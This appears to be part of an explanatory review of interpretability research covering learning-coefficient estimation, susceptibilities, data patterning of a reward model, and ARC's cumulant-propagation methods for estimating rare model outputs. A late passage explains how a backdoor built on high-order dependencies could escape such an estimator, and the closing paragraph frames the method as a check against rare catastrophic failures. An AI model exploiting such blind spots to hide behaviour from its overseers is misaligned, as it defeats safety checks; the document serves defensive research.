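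If the loss rises quadratically in all d directions of weight space, the learning coefficient λ is d/2. A direction along which the loss stays constant adds nothing to λ. Symmetries that change the weights but not the model's function provide such directions, but according to van Nierop's count, they lower GPT-2's maximum coefficient by only 1.3%. Any larger reduction has to come from the data and from what the model has learned.

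The coefficient doesn't depend on how we write the weights. If we replace w₁ with v₁ = 10w₁, the circle becomes an ellipse with an area of 10πε, but the exponent is still 1. Lau and colleagues prove this for every smooth, reversible change of variables. Near w*, such a change multiplies small volumes by a factor that stays between two fixed positive numbers, so the exponent stays the same. The curvature of the loss does depend on how we write the weights, and is 100 times smaller along the v₁ axis than along the w₁ axis, although the model is the same.

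### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure V(ε) directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead disturb the weights at random and measure how much the loss rises on average:

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss of the disturbed weights − loss at w*)

Here n is the number of training examples and β is 1/log n. The disturbed weights come from a distribution in which the probability of w falls exponentially with nβ times its loss and with its squared distance from w*. For the loss w₁² + w₂², if we ignore the distance term, the average rise in loss is 1/(nβ), so the estimate is 1, which is the correct value.

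Researchers draw these weights using *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, which resembles ordinary training except that each step also adds random noise and pulls the weights back toward w*. Lau and colleagues found the estimates accurate for deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where theory gives the true coefficient. *From Global to Local* (2025), a benchmark that uses such networks, reports that samplers with an adaptive step size for each weight are more accurate. Murfet and colleagues (2024) tracked the coefficient in a small language model during training and used it to divide training into stages.

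For ordinary language models, no known answer exists to check the estimate against, and the estimate depends on the sampler. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that the estimate for a single trained model varied log-linearly with the strength of the pull toward w*. Estimates are therefore comparable only if they use the same settings, which researchers often choose by eye. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes inspecting loss plots and rejecting settings for which the loss spikes or never levels off. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a related measure of volume that needs only a few samples and doesn't require w* to be a minimum of the loss.

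The estimate also depends on coordinates because of the sampler, even though the coefficient does not. Rotating the residual stream is harmless, because it preserves distances between weights. But doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones changes those distances, so the same pull toward w* restricts the neuron differently.

### Susceptibilities

We can learn little about a model's parts from one number for the whole model. A *susceptibility* measures how one part would respond to a small change in the training data, such as slightly more legal text. Researchers choose a quantity, such as the rise in loss when only one attention head's weights vary, and average it over the disturbed weights. The susceptibility is the rate at which this average changes as the data changes.

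Measuring a susceptibility doesn't require training a new model, because the derivative equals a covariance under the original data (Elliott and Murfet, 2026, *Susceptibilities and Patterning*). Suppose we sample two versions of a head, one that leaves every loss unchanged and one that raises the average loss by 0.1 and the loss on a particular token by 0.5. The token's loss then rises by 0 and 0.4 more than the average. The covariance of (0, 0.1) with (0, 0.4) is 0.01, and the susceptibility is its negative, −0.01. A negative value suggests that the head helps to predict this token, since damaging the head makes the prediction worse, while a positive value suggests that the head hinders the prediction.

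Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, applied this to a two-layer attention-only transformer with 3 million parameters. They calculated the susceptibilities of its 16 heads to 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, then looked for the main patterns of variation. The largest pattern was nearly the same for all heads and separated the beginnings of words from their ends. The second-largest separated the heads in the induction circuit from the rest in all four models they trained from different random seeds.

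This pattern explained only 1.8% of the variation in one layer and 0.4% in the other, but it recurred across seeds, which is good evidence that it isn't noise. Such a small effect would have been harder to interpret if researchers hadn't already known from ablations which heads formed the induction circuit. The method takes its parts, the heads, from the architecture, so it doesn't have to find directions in the residual stream.

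In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter language model. For each of 780,000 tokens in context, they calculated a list of susceptibilities, one per attention head, and then grouped tokens with similar lists into 510 clusters. Asterisks used for multiplication and for formatting fell into different clusters, while different variable names after a multiplication sign shared a cluster. The clusters therefore reflect a token's role as well as its identity.

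About half the clusters (50.8%) matched a feature from SAEs trained on the larger Pythia-70M. This agreement is encouraging, but both methods could be finding regularities in the text. The clusters remained recognisable in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, although clustering the larger models directly gave only 241 to 358 clusters. Gordon and colleagues suggest that larger models may be harder to sample, or that the clusters may blur because these models respond to many more patterns.

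### Changing a model through its data

Researchers can also use susceptibilities to predict which data would produce a desired change, then test the predictions by retraining. A successful test is stronger evidence than a cluster with a readable label. *Patterning* (2026) used susceptibilities to reweight a small language model's training data, which made the induction circuit form earlier or later.

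In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the method to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores answers for use in training other models. Reward models often prefer long or heavily formatted answers. They calculated how each training example affected performance on three groups of test questions, then reweighted the examples to improve accuracy where style pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on those questions and fell by 14.0 points where style pointed to the right answer, as expected of a model that relies less on style. Overall accuracy barely changed. The same weights also reduced the bias in models with 2 and 27 billion parameters.

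The experiment shows that susceptibilities can be useful at a realistic size. But it measured losses on test questions, not the behaviour of particular heads, so it provides little evidence about the model's internal structure. It is closer to finding out which training examples caused a problem.

### Comparing the geometry with a circuit

Researchers have estimated these quantities in language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, but without an independently identified mechanism to compare them with. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) identified one in Pythia-1B, using ablations and other interventions to find 26 attention heads and MLPs that help the model close nested brackets. They then measured the geometry of the loss for all 144 heads and MLPs at 154 points in training.

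At the end of training, the estimated coefficients ranked the components in roughly the same order as ablation did, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On natural text containing brackets, the correlation was only 0.16. Changes in curvature during training also followed changes in ablation effects, with a correlation of 0.51. However, the correlation was still 0.50 when each component's curvature was compared with the median ablation effect across the model, so most of the agreement reflects changes that all components share.

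Ji and colleagues also counted the directions in which each component's weights were tightly constrained, which is closer to what the learning coefficient measures. This count was more specific to each component, but for components of the bracket circuit it hardly followed changes in ablation effects (0.09). They suggest that once such a component has formed, it grows stronger along directions that are already constrained, so the count doesn't change.

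A more basic problem in the study is that, with standard settings, the sampler moved weights by several times their typical size and changed the model's predictions. When a pull on the weights was strong enough to prevent this, the result depended almost entirely on the pull. When the researchers kept the weights in a region where predictions stayed the same, ordinary curvature explained nearly all of the result, with a correction of about 0.03%. The number of constrained directions also kept growing as they made the test stricter, so there was no obvious point at which to read off a coefficient.

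One reply is that a measurement can be informative even if it isn't the theoretical coefficient. In the same study, estimates from the far-ranging sampler followed the model's growing ability to represent the distance to the last open bracket, while none of the local measurements did. That is a reasonable defence of the sampler as an experimental tool, though it means that the theorem about changes of variables gives little support to the numbers researchers obtain in practice.

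If the estimates were reliable, researchers could monitor every component automatically during training and notice when a new mechanism forms. Susceptibilities would indicate which data and components the mechanism involves, but researchers would still have to work out what it computes.

### Averages without samples

Researchers normally find out how often a model does something by running it on many inputs and counting. ARC wants to calculate the answer from the weights instead, an approach it calls *mechanistic estimation*. The idea grew out of its work on *heuristic arguments*, in which one assumes quantities are independent and revises the estimate if someone finds a connection between them.

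A single ReLU neuron is easy. If its input z follows a standard normal distribution, its average output is

E[ReLU(z)] = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399

and its variance is 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341. Now suppose a second-layer neuron computes ReLU(s), where s = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂). The average of s is zero. If the two first-layer neurons are independent, the variance of s is 0.341 + 0.341 = 0.682. Treating s as normally distributed then gives an average output of 0.399 × √0.682 ≈ 0.329.

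The true answer depends on how z₁ and z₂ are related:

| Relation between the inputs | True average | Estimate assuming independence | Estimate using covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.282 | 0.329 | 0.329 |
| Opposite (z₂ = −z₁) | 0.399 | 0.329 | 0.399 |
| Equal (z₂ = z₁) | 0 | 0.329 | 0 |

Including the covariance gives the exact answer in two of the three cases. The remaining error arises because s isn't normally distributed when the inputs are independent. *Cumulants* describe departures from a normal distribution. The first cumulants are the averages, the second are the variances and covariances, and all higher ones are zero for a normal distribution. *Cumulant propagation* calculates them layer by layer, up to a chosen order K. Rotating a layer's inputs rotates their cumulants, so the method needs no special axes except those of the neurons.

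### Results on random networks

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tested cumulant propagation on MLPs with random weights and random normal inputs. They ran each network on about 17 billion inputs to find its true average output, then compared cumulant propagation with sampling at the same number of arithmetic operations.

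With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 in networks with four. In networks with eight, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error depends on the ratio of depth to width, so a network twice as deep would have to be twice as wide for the same accuracy. They also prove that, at a fixed depth and for small enough errors, their method needs less computation than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width, if the network is wide enough. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU.

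The advantage so far is in the number of operations counted, not in running time. The count excludes redundant operations that better software could avoid, and some minor operations take up most of the current program's running time.

Sampling is weakest for rare events. The researchers replaced the last nonlinear function with a test of whether a value exceeded 3 and estimated how often it did, using about as much computation as running the network on 5,695 inputs. For events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, the typical error was below 30%, whereas sampling with the same amount of computation would usually find no examples. The method outperformed every alternative they tried down to a probability of nearly 1 in 57 million.

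### Trained networks and hidden correlations

These guarantees hold for random weights, but trained networks are interesting because their weights are not random. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary gradient descent, perhaps because the estimates become less accurate as training changes the weights. ARC's *Competing with sampling* also describes progress on trained two-layer MLPs, but the contest described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, which offers at least $100,000 for better algorithms, uses random networks.

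A trained network could contain dependencies that low-order cumulants do not capture. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and each is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and x₃ = x₁x₂. Every pair has zero covariance, so an estimator that uses only averages and covariances would treat the three as independent and put the probability that all three equal 1 at 1/8, when the true value is 1/4. Detecting the dependence requires third-order cumulants. A similar rule with 20 variables requires cumulants of order 20, and a full table of these for 256 neurons would have 256²⁰ entries. A backdoor that depends on such a rule could be active often enough for sampling to find it, while the estimator would still miss it.

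ARC's reply is the *matching sampling principle*, a conjecture that some mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well as sampling. For trained networks, the estimator would also receive information about how training selected the weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC's summary of the work, suggests that this information could be a more structured distribution from which the weights look like a random draw. The estimator could then calculate the effects of the structure and treat only the rest as random. This seems plausible, but finding the structure may be as hard as the interpretability problems it is meant to avoid, even if no one has to understand it.

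Calculating more cumulants doesn't always improve an estimate. A commenter on ARC's progress update on matching sampling points out that many of the series involved never converge, so adding terms can eventually make the estimate worse. Wu and colleagues found that a higher K could reduce accuracy in narrow networks. An analyst can stop at the order that works best, but needs a way to identify it.

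Language models add two difficulties. They contain attention, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of ordinary text. ARC's Jacob Hilton describes its earlier work on language models in the talk *Low probability estimation*. He reports that methods using a model's internals beat simple sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs. The best results came from importance sampling, which still runs the model but concentrates on inputs likely to produce the rare output. ARC has since moved to random MLPs, where it can prove more. The move has had some benefit, because trying to beat sampling exposed errors in earlier versions of cumulant propagation. As a network gets wider, a neuron's covariance with other neurons shrinks but its own variance doesn't, so an approximation that works for covariances fails for variances. Before the researchers corrected this and a related problem,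 wider networks did not give smaller errors.

If the method worked on frontier models, developers could use it to prevent failures that testing would miss. A failure that occurs once in a billion inputs would probably never appear in a million tests, so ordinary training could not correct it. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes estimating how often a model would cause a catastrophe and training it until the estimate is acceptably low. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, an outside introduction, contrasts this aim with the usual aim of producing explanations people can understand. Developers could act on the estimate without such an explanation, but they would have to define "catastrophe" precisely enough to calculate its probability and assume a distribution of inputs close to the one the model will receive in use.
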